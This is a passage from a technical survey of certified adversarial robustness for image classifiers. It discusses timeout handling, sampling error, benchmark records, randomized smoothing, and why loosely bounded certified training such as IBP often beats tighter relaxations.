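| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
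| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide version's, but either network could be more robust. Subtracting the percentages of certified and timed-out images from the clean accuracy leaves 10.92% of images with a counterexample on the CNN-7 and 10.76% on the wide version, so almost all of the difference in certified accuracy comes from clean accuracy and timeouts.

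Suppose that the same fraction q of the undecided images is robust on both networks. The wide network is then the more robust one if

60.28 + 14.33q > 66.04 + 6.58q

which means q > 0.74. This is plausible, since up to 1,000 seconds of searching found no counterexample for any of these images, but the data can't settle it.

The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, though by less. If both networks in a pair have the same q, the CNN-7 is ahead at 8/255 and the wide network is ahead on TinyImageNet, whatever the value of q. But q could differ between networks, so these rankings are likely rather than certain.

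The certified accuracies measure only how many images α,β-CROWN can certify within the limit. The CNN-7 is the better choice for someone who needs proofs for as many images as possible at 2/255, but determining which network is more robust requires more verification.

Some researchers exclude timeouts instead of counting them as failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a network that account for its behaviour, does this in its robustness statistics. It limited each query to 45 seconds of branch and bound, and the timeout rates in its main results were between 1% and 5%. Excluding timeouts raises certified accuracy by at most the timeout rate, so it makes little difference when that rate is 1%.

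How timeouts are counted makes a large difference for the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. Counting them as not certified gives one network a lead of nearly six points, but leaving them out and dividing the certified images by the decided ones gives 70.7% for the CNN-7 and 70.4% for the wide version. Leaving them out assumes that undecided images are robust at the same rate as decided ones, which is a guess. It also raises a verifier's score when it fails to decide hard inputs. Counting timeouts as not certified avoids both problems, and readers who have the number of timeouts can still calculate the other percentage.

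"Undecided" covers timeouts, runs that finish without a proof, and solver failures. A solver may run out of memory or fail to converge, as Maleki and colleagues say their semidefinite solver often did on some inputs. The report should count these failures separately too.

### Choosing the time limit

Timeouts account for much of an experiment's running time. The wide CIFAR-10 network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 took 1,000 seconds each, or almost 400 hours in total. A shorter limit would cut that time in proportion but leave some slower proofs unfinished.

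Kaulen and colleagues tested how much this matters when choosing between networks. For each training method, they selected the configurations that no other configuration beat on both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the selection essentially unchanged. Total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, another certified training method. These are reductions by factors of about six and seven, although the paper describes the saving as more than tenfold. Cutting the limit tenfold can't reduce the total by more than a factor of ten, because inputs decided within 100 seconds take as long as before.

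On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds to keep the same selection, and the saving was only about half. Certified accuracy usually rose with the limit on both datasets. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for choosing configurations and long ones for the final results in a paper.

These results come from comparing networks with the same architecture. A short time limit is riskier when the architectures differ, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that it may favour smaller networks. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has more than twice as many timeouts as the CNN-7, so extra time would probably raise its certified accuracy more.

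A time limit is also hard to interpret without knowing the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues ran each verification on an H100, a much faster graphics processor than the A10G available to entrants in this year's competition, so a verifier can do far more branching in 100 seconds on the H100 than on the A10G.

Saving the time at which the verifier decides each input lets you compute certified accuracy at any shorter time limit without rerunning the verifier, unless it changes its strategy according to the limit. If a plot of certified accuracy against time is still rising at the limit, a longer run would certify more inputs.

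### Sampling error

Verifying a whole test set often takes too long, so many papers use a random sample. With n inputs and a certified share p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Inputs | Margin of error at p = 50% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

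Li and colleagues used 100 inputs in their benchmark, and Deshmukh and colleagues used 512 per budget. Maleki and colleagues don't give a sample size, but every percentage in their main results is even, which would fit a sample of 50. The 5.76-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 could easily vanish or reverse on a sample of 100 images.

If the experiment covers all 10,000 test images, the certified accuracy on that test set has no sampling error, and the margin of ±1 point applies to claims about new images of the same kind. Claims about a training method have another source of error, because retraining gives a different network. When Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the results reached 0.5 points. The differences in certified accuracy between the networks, 0.89 points at 8/255 and 0.54 points on TinyImageNet, are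 therefore weak evidence about the benefit of width.

The formula fails when p is close to 0 or 1. Mao and colleagues put the certified accuracy of their PGD-trained networks at about 0% because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For this result, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But if 26% of the images were certifiable within that limit, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The true figure may well be close to zero, but ten images are too few to establish that.

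All of this assumes a random sample. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark instead contains ten images per network, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had timed out on three of each ten, compared with between 1.3% and 14.3% of images in the full test sets. The share of such a benchmark that a tool solves is some evidence of the tool's performance, but it is not an estimate of any network's certified accuracy.

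### Comparing verifiers input by input

Two verifiers that run on the same inputs can be compared much more precisely than the margins of error above suggest. Suppose verifier A certifies 60 of 100 inputs and verifier B certifies 52. If they had run on separate random samples, the difference of 8 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and nothing would follow. On a shared sample, the result depends on how many inputs only one of them certified:

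| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by both | 52 | 36 |
| Only by A | 8 | 24 |
| Only by B | 0 | 16 |
| By neither | 40 | 24 |
| Margin of error of the difference | ±5 points | ±12 points |

Inputs on which A and B agree don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. All eight disagreements in case 1 would then favor the same verifier, whichever it was, about 0.8% of the time, so case 1 is good evidence that A certifies more. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would occur about 27% of the time, so case 2 is very weak evidence, even though the totals are 60 and 52 in both cases.

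If A's bounds are provably at least as tight as B's, and both finish in time, the entry for "only by B" must be zero. Any other value indicates a bug, a numerical error or a difference in setup, such as mismatched preprocessing. Comparing only the totals could miss any of these problems.

The separate counts also show whether two verifiers are worth combining. In case 1, adding B to A gains nothing, while in case 2 a cascade of both would certify 76 inputs. A cascade also helped on Maleki and colleagues' first network at a budget of 0.25, where the linear relaxation certified 14% of the inputs, the semidefinite one 22%, and the cascade 36%. Since 14 and 22 sum to 36, no input was certified by both. The linear relaxation supplied more than a third of the cascade's proofs, although the totals alone would make it look like a weaker substitute for the semidefinite one. If the sample did contain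 50 inputs, the disagreements split 11 to 7, which is too even to show that either relaxation certifies more.

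## Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 became the usual test

In 2017 and 2018, verifier developers mostly reported solving times and certified radii for a small number of inputs. By 2020, papers on certified training were reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images certified at a few agreed perturbation budgets, usually on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This change came mainly from people who trained networks, because radii on a few images could not show that a whole network was robust.

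### From solving times to percentages

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. To study robustness, they tested one network at five points, using five budgets for each. For each of the 25 cases, they reported whether the network was robust and how many seconds the check took. A percentage would have meant little with so few points.

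Faster methods soon made it practical to verify image classifiers. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, an early form of linear bound propagation, and reported average certified radii and running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On small networks, the exact radii from Reluplex were at most two to three times as large as Fast-Lin's, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster. The CROWN paper later that year used the same format, with Fast-Lin as the baseline.

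Certified training needed a different kind of evidence, a proven limit on a network's test error under attack. This limit, called provable error, is 100% minus certified accuracy. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proved that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could push the test error of an MNIST network with one hidden layer above 35%. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) lowered that limit to 5.8% with a convolutional network. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) also counted certified test images, on CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST. Gowal and colleagues then used IBP to prove error limits of 8.05% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

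A provable error of 5.8% could still result from a fragile network or a verifier with loose bounds. Tjeng and colleagues found that the exact error for the same network was 4.38%, which was good evidence that provable error could be close to the exact error on certifiably trained networks.

By 2020, papers reported results in much the same format as they do now. For example, *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) reported 78.4% clean accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

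### Why researchers settled on the percentage

Unlike margins or radii, certified accuracy can be compared directly with clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so readers can see how much of each is lost in making a network certifiable. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call it the primary metric in certified training. They train a certifiable "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's clean accuracy is 9.46 points lower than the teacher's and its accuracy under attack is 4.02 points lower, but its certified accuracy is 65.08%, compared with about zero for the teacher.

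Certified accuracy also reflects how a network was trained. Tightness compares verifiers on a fixed network, but every certified training paper produces its own networks, with different worst-case margins. In the August 2022 leaderboard compiled by Li and colleagues, the best certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 came from a network certified with interval bounds. Interval bounds are among the loosest available, so a ranking by tightness would have put that verifier near the bottom. The leaderboard's ranking is more useful to someone who wants a certifiably robust classifier.

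Certified accuracy also needs no exact worst-case margin as a reference, which matters on larger networks, where computing one is usually out of reach.

Computing time was a major reason for the choice of datasets. An MNIST image has 784 input values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, compared with 150,528 for a typical ImageNet photograph. In the survey by Li and colleagues, some early complete methods, including Reluplex, scaled only to MNIST. Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound scaled to CIFAR-10, and the faster linear relaxations scaled to TinyImageNet. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were therefore the natural datasets for comparing slow verifiers with fast ones.

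### The standard budgets

Percentages can be compared across papers only if the papers use the same perturbation budget. The standard budgets became 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger value in each pair came from work on attacks by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), whose *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made PGD training popular. Raghunathan and colleagues, and Wong and Kolter, had used 0.1 in their main results.

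The perturbation budgets are much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 because MNIST images are simpler. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so the two are still easy to tell apart after a change of 0.3. The larger CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031, about a tenth as much.

The two budgets for one dataset can favour different networks, so reporting only one can mislead readers about both networks. SortNet is an architecture in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. A perturbation within the budget ε can lower the margin by at most 2ε, so one run of the network is enough to certify any correctly classified image with a margin above 2ε. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while their own ReLU network certifies 35.84%. At 2/255, the ReLU network does better, certifying 65.08% to SortNet's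 56.94%.

Many papers now also use the same architecture, CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen and colleagues describe as the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Even so, results from different papers are not fully comparable. De Palma trained CC-Dist, another method with an adversarially trained teacher, six times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and reports a mean certified accuracy of 64.43%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it reached only 59.80%. They say more tuning might narrow this 4.63-point gap, which is far larger than their own method's half-point lead over CC-Dist's published result.

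### The best deterministic results

A deterministic certificate is a proof that can be wrong only because of bugs or rounding. The table gives the best deterministic results for the four standard budgets, with IBP's 2018 results as a starting point. The 2022 figures come from the leaderboard by Li and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed work up to 1 August of that year.

| Dataset and budget | IBP in 2018 | Best in August 2022 | Best since |
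|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 97.95% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 93.20% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 60.5% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 40.06% | 41.78% |

The newest MNIST figures are from 2026, when Melis and colleagues reached 98.53% at 0.1 and Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% at 0.3 by retuning plain IBP training. On CIFAR-10, the 66.04% at 2/255 is for the CNN-7 in this year's competition benchmark, discussed in the previous section. The record at 8/255 is 41.78%, which *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports after adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the training set. The extra images raised certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points, so this result should be considered separately from those that use only the original training images.

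Little improvement is still possible on MNIST. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the network by Melis and colleagues has 98.55% accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could certify at most two more of the 10,000 test images. At 0.3, several methods score within a few tenths of a point of each other, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance has probably reached a barrier. They advise treating small advances on this benchmark with caution, which seems right because the 94.00% record is only two images ahead of the next-best result.

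Since 2018, the record certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 16 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but by less than ten at 8/255. Most of the gain at 8/255 came from architectures like SortNet. Melis and colleagues' best result for a ReLU network at that budget is 35.84%, less than four points above IBP's 2018 result.

### Records for Euclidean perturbations

Another group of papers limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation (its ℓ₂ norm). Most deterministic results here come from networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the certified radius of a correctly classified image as its margin divided by √2, so a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of about 0.21 with no separate verifier.

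The usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 without generated training data. The same network reached 79.2% with generated data, and a version twice as large reached 81.7%. The best deterministic result on the 2022 leaderboard was 59.16%.

These percentages are much better than those for box-shaped regions, but they apply to smaller changes in the input. The largest box inside a Euclidean ball of radius r in d dimensions has half-width r/√d. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness only in a box of half-width 0.65/255, about a third of the smaller standard budget.

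Reporting results at three radii also shows changes in ranking that results at a single radius can't show. Among the networks trained without generated data, the larger LipNeXt model scores higher than an older architecture called AOL at 36/255 (73.2% to 64.0%), but lower at 108/255 (43.3% to 49.0%).

Hu and colleagues also certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, using networks with about two billion parameters. As recently as 2022, Li and colleagues wrote that only probabilistic methods gave useful certificates on ImageNet.

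### Probabilistic certificates

The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure and not to the original network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the radius

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

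Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower confidence limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies per image, and a 0.1% chance of error. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is about 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, the largest possible at these settings.

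This explains much of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 budgets. Covering a box of half-width 2/255 takes a Euclidean radius of at least 0.43, which smoothing can readily certify. A half-width of 8/255 takes a radius of at least 1.74, which requires at least twice as much noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. On the 2022 leaderboard, smoothing held the top two places at 2/255, with 68.2% and 63.8%, but did not appear in the top five at 8/255. Its 68.2% is higher than the best deterministic result in the table above, but the two kinds of result should not share a ranking, because smoothing gives a statistical guarantee about a vote rather than a proof about a network.

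On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead of deterministic methods at larger radii. The 2022 leaderboard lists 45% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, twice the deterministic figure from 2026. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still uses the 2022 leaderboard as its baseline. It reports that diffusion-based methods beat its own on ImageNet, although its method is 9 to 12 times faster.

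Some recent figures define size differently. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) replaces the radius with a measure called ALM, which equals the radius only when the noise is the same in every direction. It reports 94% on MNIST at an ALM of 2.25, where the best earlier method in its table has 40%. Because its noise varies between pixels, the 94% is not a record for a radius of 2.25.

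The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 records are also inconsistent. It lists a best result of 65.6% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 81% at 0.25. Any image certified at 0.25 is also certified at 0.14, so the true record at the smaller radius was at least 81%. The mismatch probably arose because each paper reported only the radii customary for its type of method.

### What the standard tests leave out

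Certified accuracy at one budget doesn't show how quickly it falls as the budget grows. The canary paper measures this decline well for its CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP. It tests every multiple of 1/255 up to 10/255, then 12/255, 14/255 and 16/255, and records the largest budget at which each image is certified. Fixed budgets can also be a poor match for unusual networks. *BernBRS* (2026), which studies networks built from Bernstein polynomials, uses training budgets of 0.01 or less on MNIST, so its results don't belong in a table of results at 0.1 and 0.3.

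Small independent changes to every pixel are also only one way to alter an image. Li and colleagues list others, including rotations, patches that cover part of the image, and attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. To check rotations, a verifier can split the range of angles into tiny intervals and bound the pixel changes in each. A network with high certified accuracy at 8/255 may have no guarantee against a rotation of a few degrees, since rotating an image can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

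Large modern architectures are mostly missing too. Standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt reaches billions of parameters, but it has no attention layers and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features.

Tasks other than image classification need different scores. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that assign a class to every pixel. Each image then has thousands of answers, so a single yes or no can't record whether the network is correct and robust, and the user has to decide how many pixels may change class. Researchers have also certified object detectors, speech recognisers and control systems, and the verification competition includes several benchmarks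 without images.

Papers on image classification are already starting to use other datasets. De Palma leaves out MNIST and uses CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, where CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images at 1/255. Kaulen and colleagues move MNIST to an appendix and report 30.67% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, above the 28.19% that Melis and colleagues present as the state of the art. Hu and colleagues add CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. *BernBRS* keeps MNIST but adds GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset. CIFAR-10 appears in all of these papers, so it is the safest choice for comparing a new result with earlier ones. TinyImageNet leaves more room for improvement.

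## Training and tuning networks for certified accuracy

Much of the rise in certified accuracy since 2018 has come from better training. Certified training raises a verifier's bound on the training images and, perhaps surprisingly, networks trained with loose bounds often end up with higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter ones. Careful tuning matters too, sometimes as much as the choice of method.

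### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained one small convolutional architecture on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then verified each network at a perturbation radius of 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. One of the five, hBox, is the hybrid-zonotope relaxation whose bounds are provably at least as tight as those of IBP.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
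|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The middle column gives tightness as CR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of inputs certified against the budget. CR-AUC was measured on a separate, normally trained network, so it doesn't show how tight each relaxation is on the network trained with that relaxation.

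CROWN gives the tightest bounds of the five methods on the ordinary network, but training with it gave 16.6 points less certified accuracy than training with IBP. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, since ten IBP runs with different seeds all certified at least 85.0%. IBP also came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture tested at large budgets. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

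The effect mostly disappears for small perturbations. On MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% with a fully connected network, compared with 89.5% for IBP. With the convolutional network, DeepZ certified 94.9% and IBP 94.6%.

A loose relaxation may fail to certify robust inputs, so verifying each network with the relaxation used to train it could have distorted the comparison. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by checking every network with the same complete verifier. On a small MNIST network at perturbation radius 0.3, IBP training still reached 77.23% certified accuracy, while training with DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN, reached 66.69%. The gap therefore comes from the trained networks rather than from the relaxation used to verify them.

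### What a perfect optimiser would find

If training always found the best possible weights, a dominating relaxation could never do worse. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let CA(θ, ε, r) be the certified accuracy of a network with weights θ at budget ε, using relaxation r. If r₁ is tighter than r₂ on every network, then

max over θ of CA(θ, ε, r₁) ≥ max over θ of CA(θ, ε, r₂)

To prove this, let θ₂ be the best weights for r₂. On that network, r₁ certifies every input that r₂ does, so CA(θ₂, ε, r₁) is at least CA(θ₂, ε, r₂). The best weights for r₁ must have a certified accuracy under r₁ of at least CA(θ₂, ε, r₁).

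Their MNIST results illustrate the theorem. When they ran hBox on the IBP-trained network, it certified 86.8% of the images, the same as IBP. So there are weights with which hBox certifies at least 86.8%, but training with hBox found weights that gave only 83.7%.

The theorem doesn't explain the shortfall. Training lowers a loss on the training images rather than maximising the number of certified test images, so even a perfect optimiser could miss the weights that certify the most. The theorem also doesn't apply to CROWN and IBP, since neither dominates the other. CROWN certified only 46.7% of the images on the IBP-trained network.

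### Why tight bounds are harder to train with

Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This works well only if the slope at the current weights predicts well how the loss changes nearby. Jovanović and colleagues identify two ways tighter relaxations violate this condition.

**Discontinuity** means that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. Take an input x between −1 and 1, a trainable weight w, and the margin

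m = 1 + ReLU(x + w)

For any w between −1 and 1, the worst-case margin is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by 0 if w ≤ 0 and by x + w if w > 0, so its bound on the margin is 1 at w = −0.01 but only 0.01 at w = 0.01. The bound is flat at w = −0.01, so its gradient there does not reflect the drop. The drop comes from the same slope rule that made CROWN miss an easy proof earlier. hBox bounds can also jump, because hBox switches from an interval to an exact expression when a neuron becomes stable. IBP and DeepZ bounds are always continuous.

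**Sensitivity** means that the bound is a complicated function of the weights, which can create local optima where training gets stuck. DeepZ has this problem even though its bounds never jump. For a small example, let x again lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = ReLU(x + w) − x − 1.5w

For w between −1 and 1, the worst-case margin and the two bounds are:

- exact: −0.5w
- DeepZ: (w² − w − 1)/2
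- IBP: −1 − 1.5w

DeepZ is at least as tight as IBP over this whole range. Suppose we train from w = 0.7 to raise the bound. IBP's bound rises as w falls, so training lowers w, and at w = −1 IBP proves a margin of 0.5. DeepZ's bound is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0.5, so training from 0.7 raises w. It stops at w = 1, where the bound is −0.5 and any small change in w lowers it. The exact margin also improves as w falls, so here only training on the looser IBP bound moves w in the right direction.

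The parabola appears because the slope of DeepZ's lower line, (1 + w)/2, depends on w and multiplies another expression containing w. Such products build up from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights along the gradient and express the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in the size of the shift. The degree is 1 for IBP and at most 2 × 3 × 100² = 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer. A high degree allows many local optima but does not guarantee any.

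The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment that deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened each neuron's interval by a fixed amount on both sides. The others widened it by an amount that never exceeded the fixed one but jumped as the interval's ends moved. These versions were about equally tight but differed in how often they jumped. With a maximum widening of 1, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.8% with the fewest jumps to 79.0% with 300 times as many and 57.0% with 1,000 times as many. The fixed version, which was continuous and looser than all the others, reached 80.0%.

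A few jumps therefore harm training less than the added tightness helps it, while very many harm it far more. With a maximum widening of 0.01, every version scored between 85% and 87%. The experiment shows that discontinuity can ruin training, but not how much of CROWN's deficit is due to it. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to improve the tighter relaxations directly by changing the lines that bound each ReLU. Making a relaxation continuous or less sensitive often made it looser, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

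### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, tight bounds should outperform loose ones when the loss is smoother. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at each set of weights with its average over Gaussian perturbations of those weights. They prove that the averaged loss and its slope are both continuous. In the first example above, CROWN's sudden drop would become a gradual decline.

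The average is too slow to compute exactly, so PGPE and RGS approximate it. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of perturbed weights and needs no gradients. RGS averages the gradients at two perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network with ordinary training and with PGPE.

| Dataset and budget | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
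|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beats IBP in all four settings, but much of the reversal comes from IBP doing 3 to 4 points worse than in the ordinary runs. The PGPE runs started from a PGD-trained network, while the ordinary runs started from weights designed for IBP training. This probably put IBP at a disadvantage, since its bounds are extremely loose on PGD-trained networks.

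The RGS results are easier to interpret because those runs used the same settings as ordinary training. On MNIST at 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% and lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%, so smoothing does help the tighter bound, at least at this budget.

At the larger perturbation budgets, ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four methods in the table. At 8/255, smoothing made DeepPoly slightly worse. Either the approximation was too crude or the shape of the loss does not fully explain the results, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes.

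PGPE needs no gradients, so it also allows training with bounds that are computed by optimisation. On a very small MNIST network at perturbation radius 0.1, certified accuracy was 82.46% with ordinary IBP training, 85.00% with DeepPoly and PGPE, and 85.15% with α-CROWN and PGPE. The difference between DeepPoly and α-CROWN is only 15 images, but α-CROWN had just one round of slope tuning.

Training with the tighter DeepPoly bound works well on larger networks at small budgets. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP training, 53.16% with ordinary DeepPoly training, and 54.91% with DeepPoly and RGS. DeepPoly beat IBP here even without smoothing, so the paradox depends on the architecture as well as the budget. On a wider version of the network, DeepPoly with RGS certified 59.34%, three points more than MTL-IBP, the method used to train the networks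 in this year's verification competition. But the best overall result is still 64.41%, which the looser MTL-IBP reaches on CNN-7, a bigger network that DeepPoly is too slow to train.

### How IBP training makes IBP bounds tight

IBP is very loose on an ordinary network, but not on one trained with IBP. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this by dividing the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs by the width of the box that IBP computes. A ratio of 1 means that IBP's box is exact. They calculated the ratio for input changes small enough that no neuron switches between active and inactive.

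The three-input network from the tightness comparison illustrates what the ratio measures. If both hidden neurons stay active, h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which has a range of width 4e. IBP gives a range of width 8e, so the ratio is 0.5. IBP's range is wider because x₂ has a plus sign in h₁ and a minus sign in h₂, and IBP adds the sizes of these two contributions even though they cancel in the sum.

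For a network with two linear layers, IBP is exact only if such cancellation never happens, meaning that all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. With ten inputs and ten outputs, this requirement leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weights free to choose.

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the expected ratio before training is about 0.056, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. IBP training raises the ratio to as much as 0.98, because the loss penalises the extra width that cancellation causes.

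Clean accuracy falls as a result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing PGD training with IBP training raised a four-layer network's ratio from 0.001 to 0.803 and lowered its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%. At 8/255, the ratio rose from 0.007 to 0.977 and clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.2%. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to the restrictions on the weights, which leave the network less able to fit the data.

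This also partly explains the paradox. IBP has the lowest tightness in the table above because it was measured on an ordinary network, where a lot of cancellation occurs. On a network trained with IBP, its bounds are among the best available. The ratio measures how tight IBP's bounds are on one network, so it can't be used to rank verifiers.

### Mixing loose bounds with attacks

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, so training with it restricts the weights more than necessary. The hybrid methods mentioned earlier offset this by also using an attack, which underestimates that loss.

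SABR first runs PGD to find a point near the worst case. It then places a small box around that point, inside the original box, and applies IBP only to the small box. The ratio λ sets the small box's size relative to the original, so λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training and λ = 0 gives PGD training. MTL-IBP instead uses the original box for both losses and adds α times the IBP loss to (1 − α) times the PGD loss.

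On the three-input network with x₃ = 1 and e = 0.4, the exact worst-case margin is 0.2 and IBP's bound is −0.6. Suppose PGD finds the worst point, where x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0. With λ = 0.25, SABR could use the box where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both hidden neurons then have inputs between 0.1 and 0.5, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The usual loss for a two-class problem is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. It gives:

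| Training loss | Value |
|---|---|
| PGD (the true worst case here) | 0.60 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 | 0.64 |
| SABR with λ = 0.25 | 0.69 |
| IBP | 1.04 |

Both hybrid losses are much closer to the true worst case than the IBP loss is. Neither is guaranteed to be an upper bound, since the attack may miss the worst point. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

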